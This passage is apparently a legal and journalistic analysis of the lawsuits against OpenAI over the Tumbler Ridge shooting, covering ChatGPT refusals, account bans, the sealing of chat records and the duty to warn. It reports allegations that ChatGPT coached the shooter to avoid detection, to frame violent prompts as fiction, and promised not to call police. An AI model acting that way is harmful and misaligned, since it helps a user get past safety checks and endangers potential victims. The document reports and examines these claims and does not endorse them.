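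The first and third figures give a very rough refusal rate. ChatGPT refused about 18% of the shooter's messages if she wrote all 10,000, or about 36% if the total includes ChatGPT's replies, which would make up about half. Both estimates assume that the figures cover the same period and that the true numbers are close to the minimums OpenAI gave. Neither is very informative unless we know how many of her prompts were dangerous, because she may also have used ChatGPT for ordinary things like homework.

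A count of refusals is also weak evidence of what she eventually obtained. Someone refused four times may get the same thing on the fifth attempt, and that one failure of the safeguards is what matters. This is a real possibility here, since the plaintiffs say ChatGPT taught her how to avoid its safeguards.

The refusals that OpenAI presents as proof that ChatGPT behaved responsibly were also warnings. If hundreds were on the first account, the reviewers had a long record of a user asking for things she should not have. If most were on the second, ChatGPT kept refusing requests from a user whom OpenAI had already removed once. A refusal doesn't necessarily alert anyone, and many refusals concern minor matters, but OpenAI would still have to explain why so many did not lead to a review of the second account. It could answer much of this by publishing the number of refusals on each account.

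The absence of the school's name helps OpenAI argue that it had no duty like a psychotherapist's, which arises when a patient threatens "a readily identifiable person". It matters less to the concealment claim, because the RCMP could have visited the shooter in June 2025 without knowing which building she might attack. It also doesn't contradict the allegation about the final conversation, since she could have discussed a school shooting without naming the school.

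### The charge of selective quotation

OpenAI concedes there is "no question" that the shooter's messages involved violent content, but says the plaintiffs "selectively quote and characterize" her conversations and omit messages that undermine their case. In its motion, quoted by The Canadian Press, the company says the complete record of one conversation the plaintiffs quote shows ChatGPT refusing to engage with her "harmful and dangerous" talk and imploring her "to get help immediately".

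The Canadian Press reports this soon after describing the exchange about West Edmonton Mall, so OpenAI may well be talking about that conversation. Both descriptions could be accurate, since ChatGPT might have begged her to get help and, a few lines later, promised not to turn her in. Johnson's version has an ellipsis between "I'm taking this seriously" and "I'm not calling the cops", and the missing words might include an appeal to get help.

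The charge of selective quotation is probably true to some extent, since the victims' lawyers naturally chose the worst passages, as OpenAI's lawyers chose the best. But that wouldn't make the quoted replies acceptable, and it has little to do with the concealment claim. Even if all of ChatGPT's replies had been kind and sensible, OpenAI's leaders could still have had a bad reason for not calling the police about the user.

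### How the records became public

When Niki Sharma announced British Columbia's suit in September, she said of OpenAI's refusal to share the records, "We should all be asking them why." In its reply to Weichel, OpenAI expressed sympathy for the victims and said it remained committed to working with governments and police, but it did not explain the refusal.

Parts of the conversations became public anyway. In the autumn, Mother Jones published two articles by Mark Follman reporting that ChatGPT had helped the shooter get around its safeguards and had encouraged her interest in weapons. The second article relied on several unnamed sources.

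By early November the plaintiffs had quoted the conversations in their amended complaints and in briefs opposing OpenAI's attempt to move the cases to British Columbia. The province had attached the complete logs to its complaint as Exhibit 1. OpenAI had earlier refused to share the logs, but presumably handed them over in the litigation.

The remaining dispute was about whether the public could read them. When a court seals a document, the judge and the parties can still use it, but outsiders cannot see it. OpenAI and Altman wanted all the quoted conversations sealed, and offered three grounds:

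- the RCMP's continuing investigation of the shooting
- the Stored Communications Act, a US law that restricts when companies may disclose their users' electronic communications
- British Columbia's privacy law

Corley rejected all three on 3 December. She found that OpenAI and Altman had not shown specific, compelling reasons for secrecy that outweighed the public's usual right to see court records. Neither the RCMP nor the provincial government had asked her to seal anything, and the province opposed sealing. OpenAI had not shown that the Stored Communications Act applies to ChatGPT. According to Bot Mutiny, it also had not shown that it was unable to consent to disclosure itself. Corley called OpenAI's reference to British Columbia's privacy law "vague" and noted that in more than a month nobody from the province had claimed a privacy interest. She wrote that a blanket request was "particularly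 inappropriate" because the press had already reported many of the conversations.

She did allow the parties to make narrow redactions that the plaintiffs had requested, covering references to living third parties and specific guidance on making explosives or other weapons. She refused the plaintiffs' request to also redact possible sexual content involving a minor, because ChatGPT's responses to such prompts are central to the cases.

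The judge also denied a motion by Dow Jones, which publishes the Wall Street Journal, to unseal the records. She denied it as moot, meaning her order had left nothing for the motion to decide.

The redacted passages and Exhibit 1 are still secret. Bot Mutiny reports that the judge gave the parties seven days to discuss the complete logs and 14 days to file a joint request about what should stay sealed, which would make the deadline 17 December. Of the documents still under seal, Exhibit 1 would be the most useful for deciding between the two accounts. Even a heavily redacted version could show the date of each message and whether the plaintiffs left out the appeals to get help that OpenAI describes.

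### Does the request for secrecy support the concealment claim?

The dispute over releasing the shooter's chat records supports the concealment claim only very slightly. One person's conversations could not reveal how many dangerous users OpenAI had, so keeping them sealed would have done little to protect the alleged secret.

The request to seal the records fits better with a simpler worry about how ChatGPT behaved. ChatGPT wrote the most embarrassing lines in them, and OpenAI had an obvious interest in keeping those lines out of the news while it faced dozens of lawsuits and an expected IPO. But almost any company in that position would want such records sealed, whatever its leaders had thought 18 months earlier.

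OpenAI's stated grounds could reflect honest concerns. Publishing evidence during a police investigation can influence witnesses. A company that wrongly discloses a user's messages can face legal claims, so OpenAI might reasonably have wanted a judge to decide before anyone published them. OpenAI also says it gave the RCMP information about the second account after the shooter's name became public, so it was not trying to keep everything from the police.

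The way OpenAI argued for secrecy reflects less well on it. If it was mainly worried about the investigation, it could have asked the RCMP for a letter supporting its request. If it was worried about privacy or copycat attacks, it could have proposed redacting particular names and passages, as the plaintiffs did. Instead it asked to seal everything, including material already in the press. This suggests that OpenAI wanted to keep the conversations private in general and its lawyers then looked for grounds. Lawyers routinely do this, though, and the judge found OpenAI's reasons inadequate but did not find them dishonest.

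Secrecy also hurt OpenAI, because it hid the parts of the record most favourable to the company. IT之家's *OpenAI申请驳回校园枪击案诉讼，称没有义务向警方预警* (2026) reports that OpenAI filed its motion to dismiss weeks before a less redacted version became public on 7 December. That version described the refusals and the appeals to seek help. OpenAI may have judged that the rest of the conversations would hurt it more, and the next day's headlines suggest they did.

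## What OpenAI told the public after the attack

The plaintiffs also allege that OpenAI lied after the attack when it said it had "banned" the shooter and that she had "evaded" its safeguards. In *M.G. v. Altman* (paragraphs 9–10, 40–45 and 77–81), Maya Gebala's lawyers allege that the company told users in the shooter's position how to open a new account and let the shooter come back under her real name.

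This allegation could be true even if the concealment claim is false. OpenAI could have decided honestly in June whether to contact the police, and then described the closed account misleadingly after eight people died.

### OpenAI's exact words

On 20 February, the day the story broke, OpenAI told CBC News that in June 2025 it had banned the account associated with the shooter (Kulkarni, 2026, *OpenAI had banned account of Tumbler Ridge, B.C., shooter*). Six days later O'Leary wrote to Solomon, copying three other federal ministers, that OpenAI had decided "to shut down a ChatGPT account of the perpetrator" and that "the account was banned in June 2025". Altman described the ban in almost the same words in his April letter to the town.

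Journalists often wrote that OpenAI had banned the person. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) begins by saying that the company "flagged and banned the suspect", and Claims Journal wrote that OpenAI said it had banned Van Rootselaar. This is a natural shorthand, but the plaintiffs' allegation depends on the difference between banning a person and banning an account.

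The word "evaded" is harder to trace to OpenAI. O'Leary wrote that the company had a system for detecting people who return after a ban, that it had found a second account "despite this detection system", and that it would "better prevent attempts to evade our safeguards". She did not write that the shooter had evaded anything. A Canadian Press story, paNOW's *OpenAI says Tumbler Ridge shooter evaded ban with second ChatGPT account* (2026), paraphrased her words to say that the shooter had "somehow evaded" the system. In March, Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI said the shooter "evaded the ban".

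OpenAI may have used the word about her elsewhere, perhaps in an email to a reporter. If it didn't, the plaintiffs' accusation of lying rests on a word that journalists chose. That would weaken the allegation only somewhat, because O'Leary mentioned the second account and "attempts to evade our safeguards" in the same paragraph, and most readers would conclude that the shooter had evaded the safeguards.

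### Banning an account and banning a person

The plaintiffs say that a ban keeps a person out, while a deactivation closes one account and leaves its owner free to open another. This fits the ordinary meaning of "ban", since nobody would say a library had banned a borrower if it cancelled his card and gave him a new one the next day.

But OpenAI uses "ban" and "deactivate" interchangeably. In the Help Center article that the plaintiffs cite, *Why Was My OpenAI Account Deactivated?*, OpenAI explains deactivation by describing when "account bans occur". By that usage, OpenAI's statement that it had banned the first account was true. The quoted wording is from a June 2026 version of the article, after the plaintiffs sued, but OpenAI is unlikely to have started blurring the distinction just after they accused it of doing so.

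OpenAI has also described bans as more than closing an account. Its published April 2026 procedure lists stopping a banned user from opening new accounts as one possible step. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI's detection system looks for people who lost an account over violence and "then seek to create a new account", which suggests that these bans are meant to keep people from returning.

OpenAI seems to have meant to keep people like the shooter off ChatGPT. If it made a real effort to do this and failed, "banned" fairly described its decision but not the result. If it made no real effort, the plaintiffs' charge that it lied is much stronger.

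### Did OpenAI tell banned users how to return?

The plaintiffs say OpenAI deliberately made it easy for users to return. CP24's *Tumbler Ridge families seek US$1 billion in OpenAI lawsuit* quotes their lawyers on the company's advice about opening new accounts: "Those instructions were no accident. Neither were the missing safeguards." The plaintiffs rely on the Help Center article and a support email.

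The article is weak evidence. The lawyers quote its heading about preventing future deactivations, presumably because a user has to come back before OpenAI can deactivate them again. But the article is also for people who may get their accounts back, and they could use advice on avoiding another deactivation. They include banned users who appeal, and users OpenAI suspended because a hacker seemed to be using their account or because they had not verified their identity. The article's explanations of deactivations and appeals do not tell anyone to open a new account.

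The support email is better evidence. As quoted in the complaint, it explains how to register again "immediately" by "using an alternative email address" or an "email sub-address". A sub-address is a variation on an existing address, such as name+2@example.com, that delivers to the same inbox but can look like a new address to a website, so a user would not need a second email account. Mother Jones attributed these instructions to the Help Center article, but in the complaint they come from the email.

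The quoted instructions concern accounts that have been "deleted", a word OpenAI normally uses for accounts that users close themselves. OpenAI's *Oops! You do not have an account because it has been deleted* distinguishes an account "deleted by you" from one "deactivated by our team". Someone who deleted their own account has broken no rule, and helping them sign up again is ordinary customer service. However, the email also apologises for the deactivation, which suggests that OpenAI was writing to someone whose account it had closed.

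A complaint on OpenAI's user forum, *OpenAI deactivated my account after I added $5,780 in credits*, suggests how this could happen. The user wrote that a bot kept replying with a message about deleted accounts. Much like the email in the lawsuit, the message advised signing up with a different email address or a sub-address. This is one user's report, and nothing in it suggests that the user had written about violence. But it makes it more likely that OpenAI's automated support sent this advice to people whose accounts the company had deactivated.

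The support message looks more like a badly chosen stock reply than a plan to win banned users back. If OpenAI had wanted them back, it would probably have written a message that fitted their situation or left their accounts open. The mistake still reflects badly on the company. According to O'Leary, OpenAI had a system to catch users who returned after a ban for violence, yet its support messages may have been telling some banned users how to return.

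Other OpenAI pages discouraged returning after a ban, or at least made it harder. The Help Center article says that "circumventing security or access restrictions" breaches the company's terms and can lead to deactivation, and opening a new account after a ban arguably counts as that. OpenAI's *Transparency and content moderation* says the company considers "past or repeat violations" when it chooses a penalty. The July 2026 version of the "Oops!" page says people can reuse an email address after 30 days only if the earlier account was "fully deleted (not deactivated)", but this rule doesn't stop a banned user from signing up with a different address. OpenAI may have changed the rule since June 2025, because the message in the forum complaint says that nobody can reuse an address, even after deleting an account.

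No public evidence shows that the shooter received the support email or read the article, and a teenager who used ChatGPT heavily would hardly have needed instructions for signing up again. Both points weaken any argument that the instructions caused her return, but they matter less to the charge that OpenAI misled the public. OpenAI would struggle to explain why it announced a ban if it routinely told banned users how to get around one.

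### How the second account escaped notice

The plaintiffs also allege that the second account was in the shooter's real name. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI discovered this account after the shooter's name became public, which is consistent with the allegation and suggests that staff searched for the name. If they could find the account that way in February 2026, an automatic comparison with banned accounts might have found it months earlier.

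That would have worked only if the first account was in the same name, and the police may have given OpenAI an email address or phone number that helped. OpenAI also could not sensibly block every new user who shared a name with a banned one, because some would be innocent. But Jesse Van Rootselaar is an unusual name, and a match could have prompted a reviewer to look at the new account.

According to ABC News, the amended complaint alleges that the shooter used her second account to tell ChatGPT that OpenAI had deactivated her previous one for violent content. ChatGPT then allegedly coached her on avoiding detection and told her to present violent prompts as fiction. If this is accurate, the second account should have been a more obvious warning, because on it she both discussed violence and admitted to being the kind of user OpenAI's detection system was meant to find.

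This also affects whether "evaded" was a fair word. It would be accurate for her later disguising violent requests as fiction, but hardly for her signing up again under her own name. Anyone told that she had evaded the safeguards would assume that she had found a way around them by herself. If OpenAI knew that ChatGPT had taught her how and left that out, it would have given the public a misleading impression even though the word was accurate. What OpenAI knew in February depends on how much of the second account its staff had read by then.

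It is not entirely clear when she opened that account. According to Bond, OpenAI said she created it after the deactivation, but O'Leary wrote only that she "had used" a second account, and ABC News reported that she "simply signed in using another account". Mother Jones wrote in April that the public still did not know the account's time frame.

What went wrong depends on when she opened the second account. If she opened it after June 2025, OpenAI's check on new users missed her. If she already had it, the instructions for registering again are irrelevant, and OpenAI apparently closed one of her accounts without finding the other. That would weaken the plaintiffs' argument about the support email but strengthen their argument that OpenAI had not banned the person. OpenAI's records should show when she registered.

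They should also show how effective the detection system was. O'Leary did not explain what information it compared or how many people it caught. "Banned" was a reasonable word if the system stopped thousands of returning users in 2025, because the shooter would then have got past a real barrier. If it caught almost nobody, the ban meant little, and OpenAI should have known this when it used the word. The system's failure to stop the shooter does not show which was true. Threat-assessment experts told Mother Jones that attackers often get past technology companies' restrictions.

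### Who learned about each account, and when

After the attack, OpenAI itself contacted the RCMP, who confirmed this on 20 February, according to Kulkarni. The public learned of the shooter's first ChatGPT account only through the press, and of the second several days later.

| When in 2026 | Who learned | First account | Second account |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the attack, by 20 February | RCMP | OpenAI had contacted them | Date unclear |
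| 20 February | The public | OpenAI confirmed that it had flagged and banned it | Not yet disclosed |
| 24 February | Federal ministers in Ottawa | Probably explained at the meeting | Unclear |
| 26 February | Ministers and the public | Described in O'Leary's letter | Disclosed; O'Leary wrote that police had received it "upon its discovery" |

The plaintiffs' best case that OpenAI misled people concerns the six days from 20 to 26 February. Anyone who heard on 20 February that OpenAI had banned the account would have assumed that the shooter had been off ChatGPT for eight months. If the company already knew about the second account when it spoke to CBC News, it left out a fact that would have changed how people understood the ban. O'Leary said only that OpenAI discovered the second account after the shooter's name became public, so it is unclear whether the company knew about it when it spoke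 to CBC News.

Even if OpenAI did know about the second account, it disclosed it within a week, which a company planning a lasting deception would not normally do. Disclosing it carried little risk, though, since the police already knew about the account and could have announced it themselves. OpenAI may have taken a few days because it needed to confirm who owned the account or was waiting for the police to agree to disclosure.

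According to some reports, OpenAI representatives met British Columbia officials just after the shooting and did not mention the shooter's first account. The representatives may not have known that the company had banned the shooter. If they did, their silence would be hard to defend, although they might have thought the police should hear first. It would be evidence that OpenAI was reluctant to tell politicians in February 2026, but it would not show why the company had stayed silent the previous June.

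The amended complaint, as quoted by ABC News, gives a newer version of the motive. It alleges that warning the police in June 2025 "would have required turning over chat logs" in which ChatGPT coached a teenager through mass murder. It is doubtful that a warning would have required this, since OpenAI seems to have left ChatGPT's replies out of its Florida and Brazil referrals and could perhaps have done the same here.

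### OpenAI's reply and the claim about consumers

OpenAI does not appear to have publicly answered the charge that "banned" and "evaded" were lies. In April its spokesperson declined to comment to Mother Jones on specific allegations in the Gebala suit, and the company had already declined to answer the magazine's questions about the second account. Vennavally-Rao (2026) reported in *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises ‘serious questions’ about OpenAI* that in late September the reporter who revealed some of the shooter's conversations was still trying to get answers. Kwon's denials that month were about the decision not to call the police, and the arguments for dismissal that McIntyre reported in November are about free speech and the duty to warn.

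Companies facing lawsuits often stay silent on details, so OpenAI's silence is not much evidence against it. OpenAI can also answer that it said it had banned an account and had done so.

In paragraphs 166 and 167 of the complaint, Gebala's lawyers make the broader claim that OpenAI misled consumers about ChatGPT's safety, in violation of California's Unfair Competition Law. Elsewhere they write that ChatGPT is "not the safe, essential tool the company sells it as". Bond reports that when Florida sued OpenAI and Altman in June, it similarly accused them of marketing ChatGPT as safe and reliable, including for children, without warning users that it could be dangerous.

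A general promise of safety is hard to prove false because almost no product is safe in every use. OpenAI's statement that it has a "zero-tolerance policy" on using its tools to assist in violence is more definite, which helps the plaintiffs. A parent could reasonably take it to mean that someone banned for planning violence stays banned. OpenAI would say that it was describing a rule, not promising to catch everyone who broke it. Its longer explanations, which most customers probably never read, are full of cautious phrases such as "aim to" and "seeks to identify", from which a careful reader would understand that a ban might fail.

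OpenAI's statements about the ban do little to support this broader claim, because the company made them after the attack. They cannot have persuaded anyone to use or trust ChatGPT before then, and they did not cause the victims' injuries. At most, they misled people who were deciding in late February whether ChatGPT was safe for themselves or their children. To show that OpenAI misled consumers before the attack, the plaintiffs need earlier statements and evidence that the company knew those statements gave a false picture.

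The information OpenAI left out may matter more to those consumers than the word "banned". The families' lawyers complain that after every tragedy "OpenAI promises to do better". In April the company said it had improved its "detection of repeat policy violators", but it does not appear to have published how many banned users come back or how many of them it catches. Without those figures, parents can't tell whether bans work any better now than when OpenAI closed the first account.

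## What the concealment claim must show in court

The families don't need to prove the concealment claim to win their lawsuits, and proving it wouldn't guarantee a win. Their main claim is negligence, which requires them to show that OpenAI owed them a duty of care, that it failed to take reasonable care, and that this failure caused their injuries. The state of mind of OpenAI's leaders is not part of the test. If OpenAI had a duty and a reasonable company would have called the RCMP, an honest belief that the account fell short of the referral threshold is no defence. If OpenAI had no duty, it isn't liable for negligence even if its leaders stayed silent for the reasons the plaintiffs allege.

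Motive matters more in other parts of the case. The following table assumes that California law applies, which OpenAI disputes.

| Claim or remedy | What the plaintiffs must show | Does motive matter? |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | Duty, lack of reasonable care, causation and harm | No |
| Product liability | A defect in ChatGPT, or a missing warning, that caused the harm | No |
| Aiding and abetting | OpenAI knew of the shooter's wrongdoing and gave her substantial help | No, but knowledge does |
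| Punitive damages | Malice, oppression or fraud by someone senior | Yes, a great deal |
| Unfair Competition Law | An unlawful, unfair or misleading business practice that cost the plaintiff money or property | No |

### Did OpenAI have a duty to warn?

The law doesn't usually make people protect strangers from someone else's violence. California makes an exception when a defendant has a special relationship with the dangerous person or the victim, and the best-known example is *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976). A Berkeley student had told a university psychologist that he meant to kill a young woman. He didn't name her, but the psychologist could easily have worked out who she was. The campus police detained the student at the psychologist's request but let him go because he seemed rational. Nobody warned the woman, Tatiana Tarasoff, and he killed her.

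The California Supreme Court held that a therapist who realises, or should realise, that a patient poses a serious danger of violence must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim. The psychologist in that case had called the police, which the families say OpenAI should have done.

California's legislature later narrowed therapists' liability. Under section 43.92 of the Civil Code, a psychotherapist can be liable for failing to protect people from a patient only if the patient has told the therapist of a serious threat of physical violence against a reasonably identifiable victim. A therapist who makes reasonable efforts to warn both the victim and the police cannot be sued.

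McIntyre reported that Mark Stacey thinks ChatGPT played a therapist-like role for some users, including the shooter, so he wants the court to extend the therapist's duty to OpenAI. OpenAI replies that it is not a licensed psychotherapist and, as Bot Mutiny quotes it, has no "special duty to warn".

The lack of an identifiable victim may be a bigger problem for Stacey than the lack of a licence. A court could decide that a company whose product acts like a therapist should have some of a therapist's duties, but even a therapist might have had no duty here if the shooter threatened nobody in particular in June 2025. In *Thompson v. County of Alameda* (1980), a county released a young offender who had said he would kill some child in his neighbourhood, and he did. The California Supreme Court held that the county had no duty to warn the neighbourhood, because he had not singled out any child.

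Stacey can reply that the courts in *Thompson* worried about the difficulty of warning a whole neighbourhood, whereas OpenAI needed to make only one call to the police. He can also use *Tarasoff* against OpenAI's concern about false alarms. The judges accepted that therapists are bad at predicting violence, but they thought saving lives justified some unnecessary warnings. That trade-off looks different for OpenAI, which has hundreds of millions of users and might give thousands of unnecessary warnings in a year, compared with perhaps a few in one therapist's career.

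The concealment claim could play a small part here. Once a California court has found a special relationship, it weighs policy factors that might limit the duty, including the moral blame attached to the defendant's conduct. Hiding a danger to protect a share sale would be blameworthy. However, the California Supreme Court said in *Brown v. USA Taekwondo* (2021) that these factors can't create a duty where there is no special relationship. Courts also apply them to whole categories of cases, so the motives of one company's executives may count for little.

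### Could OpenAI have taken on a duty by reviewing accounts?

The plaintiffs also argue that OpenAI took on a duty by running a procedure for reviewing dangerous users. California courts do recognize this kind of duty. Someone who volunteers to do a job that protects others must use reasonable care, and can be liable if their carelessness increases the danger or if people are harmed because they relied on the job being done.

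This argument avoids the comparison with therapists, but it is hard to say that OpenAI's review of the account made anyone less safe, because the RCMP would have known just as little about the shooter without it. The people of Tumbler Ridge also didn't rely on the review, since they presumably didn't know it existed.

An undertaking also covers only what the defendant set out to do. OpenAI says it set out to refer cases of credible and imminent risk. If its staff honestly thought this account didn't meet that threshold, OpenAI can argue that it did what it undertook to do. But it failed to do so if its leaders knew the account met the threshold and rejected the referral for business reasons. So although motive isn't an element of negligence, evidence of concealment could help the plaintiffs show that OpenAI didn't follow its own procedure.

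A judge might reasonably worry that a company could then avoid liability by never reviewing anything. But a company that stopped looking for violent users could still face product liability claims for selling a chatbot without safeguards.

The families' best way around both disputes may be to argue that OpenAI did more than fail to help. The rule that people need not protect strangers doesn't cover someone who made the danger worse. If ChatGPT encouraged the shooter or helped her plan, the ordinary duty to take reasonable care could apply without a special relationship. The chat records matter much more to this argument than the executives' emails. The families would also have to prove that ChatGPT's replies contributed to the attack, which would be hard.

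OpenAI is using a similar defence against a woman who sued over the Florida State University shooting. According to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*, the company says it could not have known of the gunman's plans and did not have to alert anyone. The first argument is harder to make in the Tumbler Ridge cases, because OpenAI's staff read some of the shooter's conversations eight months before she attacked.

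### Punitive damages and the people who decided

The concealment claim matters most for punitive damages, which a court awards on top of compensation to punish a defendant. Section 3294 of California's Civil Code allows them only for malice, oppression or fraud, which the plaintiff has to prove by "clear and convincing evidence", a higher standard than the usual "more likely than not". Malice includes despicable conduct with a wilful and conscious disregard for other people's safety.

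If OpenAI's reviewers misread the account or applied too strict a rule, that would probably be negligence at most. But a jury could easily find malice if executives believed that the shooter might kill people and kept quiet to protect the company's valuation. The plaintiffs don't strictly need to prove the whole concealment claim to show malice. An email showing that a senior executive thought the shooter was likely to attack someone and didn't care would be enough, even if the IPO wasn't a motive.

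Section 3294 also lists concealment as a kind of fraud, but that may not help the plaintiffs much. Concealment there means hiding an important fact in order to deprive someone of property or legal rights, or otherwise injure them. The plaintiffs say OpenAI hid the scale of violent use to protect itself and was willing to risk harm to people in Tumbler Ridge, which sounds more like malice.

The Pinto comparison makes more sense here than as evidence of what OpenAI's leaders thought. In *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Company* (1981), a California appeals court upheld punitive damages against Ford over a Pinto that caught fire, because there was evidence that management knew of the danger and chose to save money rather than fix it. The trial judge had cut the jury's punitive award from $125 million to $3.5 million.

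*Grimshaw* is also unfavorable to some of the families. A woman had died in the same car, and the court refused to let her heirs seek punitive damages because California doesn't allow them for wrongful death. A dead person's estate can sometimes claim them separately, for what the person suffered before dying. Maya Gebala survived, so this restriction doesn't apply to her.

A company is liable for punitive damages only if an officer, director or "managing agent" committed the wrongful act, authorised it, approved it afterwards, or knowingly kept on an employee who was dangerous to others. The California Supreme Court explained in *White v. Ultramar* (1999) that a managing agent must have substantial discretion over decisions that ultimately determine company policy, so supervising other employees isn't enough.

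This may be why the plaintiffs named Chris Lehane in the September complaints and alleged that Altman ratified the decision. Altman is an officer, and Lehane, as global affairs chief, probably counts as an officer or managing agent too. If an ordinary manager on the investigations team made the decision and nobody above them heard about it, the plaintiffs would probably get no punitive damages, even if that manager had a terrible motive.

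Even if OpenAI defeats the allegations about both men, the plaintiffs may be able to point to other decision-makers. Jason Kwon told Bond that the investigators and the legal department set the standards for referrals. The people in charge of those standards were arguably deciding company policy, which could make them managing agents. But the plaintiffs would have lost much of their evidence of motive, since a lawyer or investigator has less obvious reason than a public-relations chief to worry about bad publicity.

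### Misleading statements and the Unfair Competition Law

The plaintiffs' claim that OpenAI misled consumers relies on California's Unfair Competition Law, which covers unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices. "Fraudulent" is broader here than in an ordinary fraud case, because a statement can qualify if it was likely to deceive the public, even if the company believed it. So if most people would have taken "banned" to mean that the shooter couldn't come back, the statement might still count as fraudulent even if OpenAI honestly believed it was accurate.

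The claim has a different weakness. Since 2004, a private plaintiff has had to show that they lost money or property because of the practice they are challenging. Someone who paid for ChatGPT because OpenAI called it safe might be able to show this, but a victim who never used ChatGPT would struggle to, however badly OpenAI had behaved.

Winning would also bring the families little money. The law lets private plaintiffs recover money the company took from them and ask for a court order, but it doesn't provide punitive damages or compensation for injuries. The plaintiffs presumably included the claim mainly for the court order.

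### How a judge treats what the plaintiffs only believe

In deciding a motion to dismiss, Judge Corley must assume that the complaint's factual allegations are true. She doesn't have to accept legal conclusions, such as a bare statement that OpenAI owed a duty. The US Supreme Court held in *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007) and *Ashcroft v. Iqbal* (2009) that the facts must also make the claim plausible, not just possible.

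Allegations made "on information and belief" can pass this test. In *Soo Park v. Thompson* (2017), the federal appeals court that covers California said plaintiffs may rely on them when the defendant controls the relevant facts or when other facts make the belief plausible. The Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs' allegations about who rejected the referral fit the first condition well, because OpenAI holds the records. They also have some support under the second, since OpenAI admits it considered a referral and the plaintiffs describe a general practice of executives approving such decisions.

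OpenAI's innocent explanation may not be enough to get the allegation of concealment dismissed. The same appeals court held in *Starr v. Baca* (2011) that a complaint survives when both sides offer a plausible explanation. It was somewhat stricter two years later in *In re Century Aluminum*, saying that facts that fit both explanations equally well aren't enough. The plaintiffs' evidence of motive in June 2025 is thin enough that there is a real risk of the allegation being dismissed under *Century Aluminum*.

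Federal Rule of Civil Procedure 9(b) sets a stricter standard for fraud claims, under which a plaintiff usually has to state who said what, when, where, and why it was false. Federal courts in California apply this rule to Unfair Competition Law claims that accuse a company of deliberate deception. The plaintiffs can easily give these details for OpenAI's statements after the attack, because O'Leary signed a dated letter. This will be harder for the years before the attack, because they need to identify particular promises of safety that consumers relied on.

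Rule 9(b) lets plaintiffs allege a person's state of mind in general terms, although *Iqbal* still requires the allegation to be plausible. Judges do let such claims proceed. The defendant in *Executive Lens LLC v. Rapkin* argued that the plaintiff hadn't properly alleged a knowing misrepresentation, but the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, where the Tumbler Ridge cases are, refused to dismiss the copyright claim.

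If Corley lets the cases continue, her decision would be very weak support for the concealment claim, though some people will probably cite it that way. She might allow the negligence claim without addressing motive, and even if she found the alleged motive plausible, she would have assumed most of the facts behind it.

Her treatment of punitive damages could affect whether the public learns the truth. Discovery covers only material relevant to the claims still in the case. If the plaintiffs can seek punitive damages, they have a good argument for access to what executives wrote about the IPO and the company's image in June 2025. If only negligence is left, OpenAI can argue that those documents are irrelevant to whether it took reasonable care.

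### OpenAI's attempt to move the cases to Canada

OpenAI first argued that the plaintiffs had sued in the wrong country. An American court can't transfer a case to a Canadian one, so the company asked it to dismiss the suits and leave the plaintiffs to file them in British Columbia. MLex's *OpenAI argues Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits belong in Canada* (2026) described such a motion on 2 September, the day the plaintiffs filed their thirty new suits. *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits* (Weichel, 2026) reported that there were dozens of these motions by 18 September.

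OpenAI argues that the shooting raises questions about British Columbia's police, mental-health treatment, gun regulation and schools, and that local judges and jurors should answer them. It also says that a California court can't force many important witnesses to testify, including police officers, school officials and the people who treated the shooter.

Both sides are partly right about the witnesses because they are referring to different parts of the case. Much of the evidence about whether a warning would have prevented the attack is in British Columbia, while almost all the evidence about why OpenAI gave no warning is in California.

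Moving the case to British Columbia could make the concealment claim harder to investigate. The province's court rules normally let a plaintiff question only one representative of a company under oath before trial, while the American federal rules allow each side ten such interviews without special permission. That difference matters a lot if about a dozen employees discussed the account. The plaintiffs could ask a British Columbia judge for permission to question more people, or ask an American court for help getting evidence for the Canadian case, but either would take time.

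The plaintiffs have warned that some families might recover little more than funeral costs in British Columbia, McIntyre reported. The judge may give this less weight than the families do. The US Supreme Court held in *Piper Aircraft v. Reyno* (1981) that less generous law abroad is not normally a reason to keep a case in America, unless the foreign court's remedy is so poor that it amounts to none. It also held that a foreign plaintiff's choice of an American court deserves less respect than an American's. OpenAI's position is slightly awkward too, because it is arguing that its own home city is an inconvenient place to be sued.

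### OpenAI's broader motion to dismiss

News reports disagree about when OpenAI filed its broader motion, which denies any duty to warn. McIntyre dates it to Wednesday 18 November, EconoTimes to 6 December and Bot Mutiny to Monday 7 December. McIntyre must be right about the original filing, because her article describing it came out on 19 November. The later dates probably come from the less redacted version, which IT之家 says became public on 7 December. The court's docket would settle the filing date.

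OpenAI denied in its motion that valuation, image or an IPO drove the decision, EconoTimes reported. The denial doesn't help the company at this stage, because the judge has to assume the opposite if the plaintiffs have alleged it properly. It could matter if the cases continue, when OpenAI will have to admit or deny each allegation in a formal answer and its executives may have to repeat the denial under oath.

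The motion also relies on the First Amendment. OpenAI argues that conversations with a chatbot deserve the same protection as books and video games. An earlier case suggests that judges may be reluctant to accept this so early in a lawsuit. When the mother of a teenage boy who killed himself sued Character Technologies, another chatbot company, the judge refused to dismiss the suit and wrote that she was "not prepared to hold" that a language model's output is speech. FIRE's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* calls the judge's analysis "cursory", though one would expect a free-speech group like FIRE to dislike the ruling. The ruling came from a trial judge in Florida, so it doesn't bind Corley.

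Even if OpenAI is right about speech, its argument seems to defend what ChatGPT wrote better than it defends the decision not to call the police. A publisher usually can't tell what a reader is planning, but OpenAI employees read what the shooter typed, and the families are suing partly over what the company did with that knowledge.

EconoTimes lists a hearing on the motion for 11 February 2027. Corley could decide the motions about Canada first. If she sends the cases there, she may never rule on whether OpenAI had a duty to warn.

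### The orders the plaintiffs want

Besides damages, the plaintiffs want the court to change how OpenAI behaves in three areas:

- referrals, where they want mandatory rules for reporting dangerous users to the police
- bans, where they object that someone who loses one account can open another
- safety claims, where they accuse the company of selling ChatGPT as safer than it is

The families could win damages for past harm and still fail to get these orders. A federal court can order a company to change its future conduct only if the plaintiff faces a real risk of future harm from that conduct. The families may find it hard to show that they in particular are likely to be hurt by another ChatGPT user. A settlement could include new rules without proof of that risk, but talks had broken down by September.

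A mandatory rule on referrals would also need a threshold, and a judge would be no better able than OpenAI to decide how many false alarms are worth accepting to prevent one attack. The judge could more easily order the company to follow its own written criteria and record every rejected referral.

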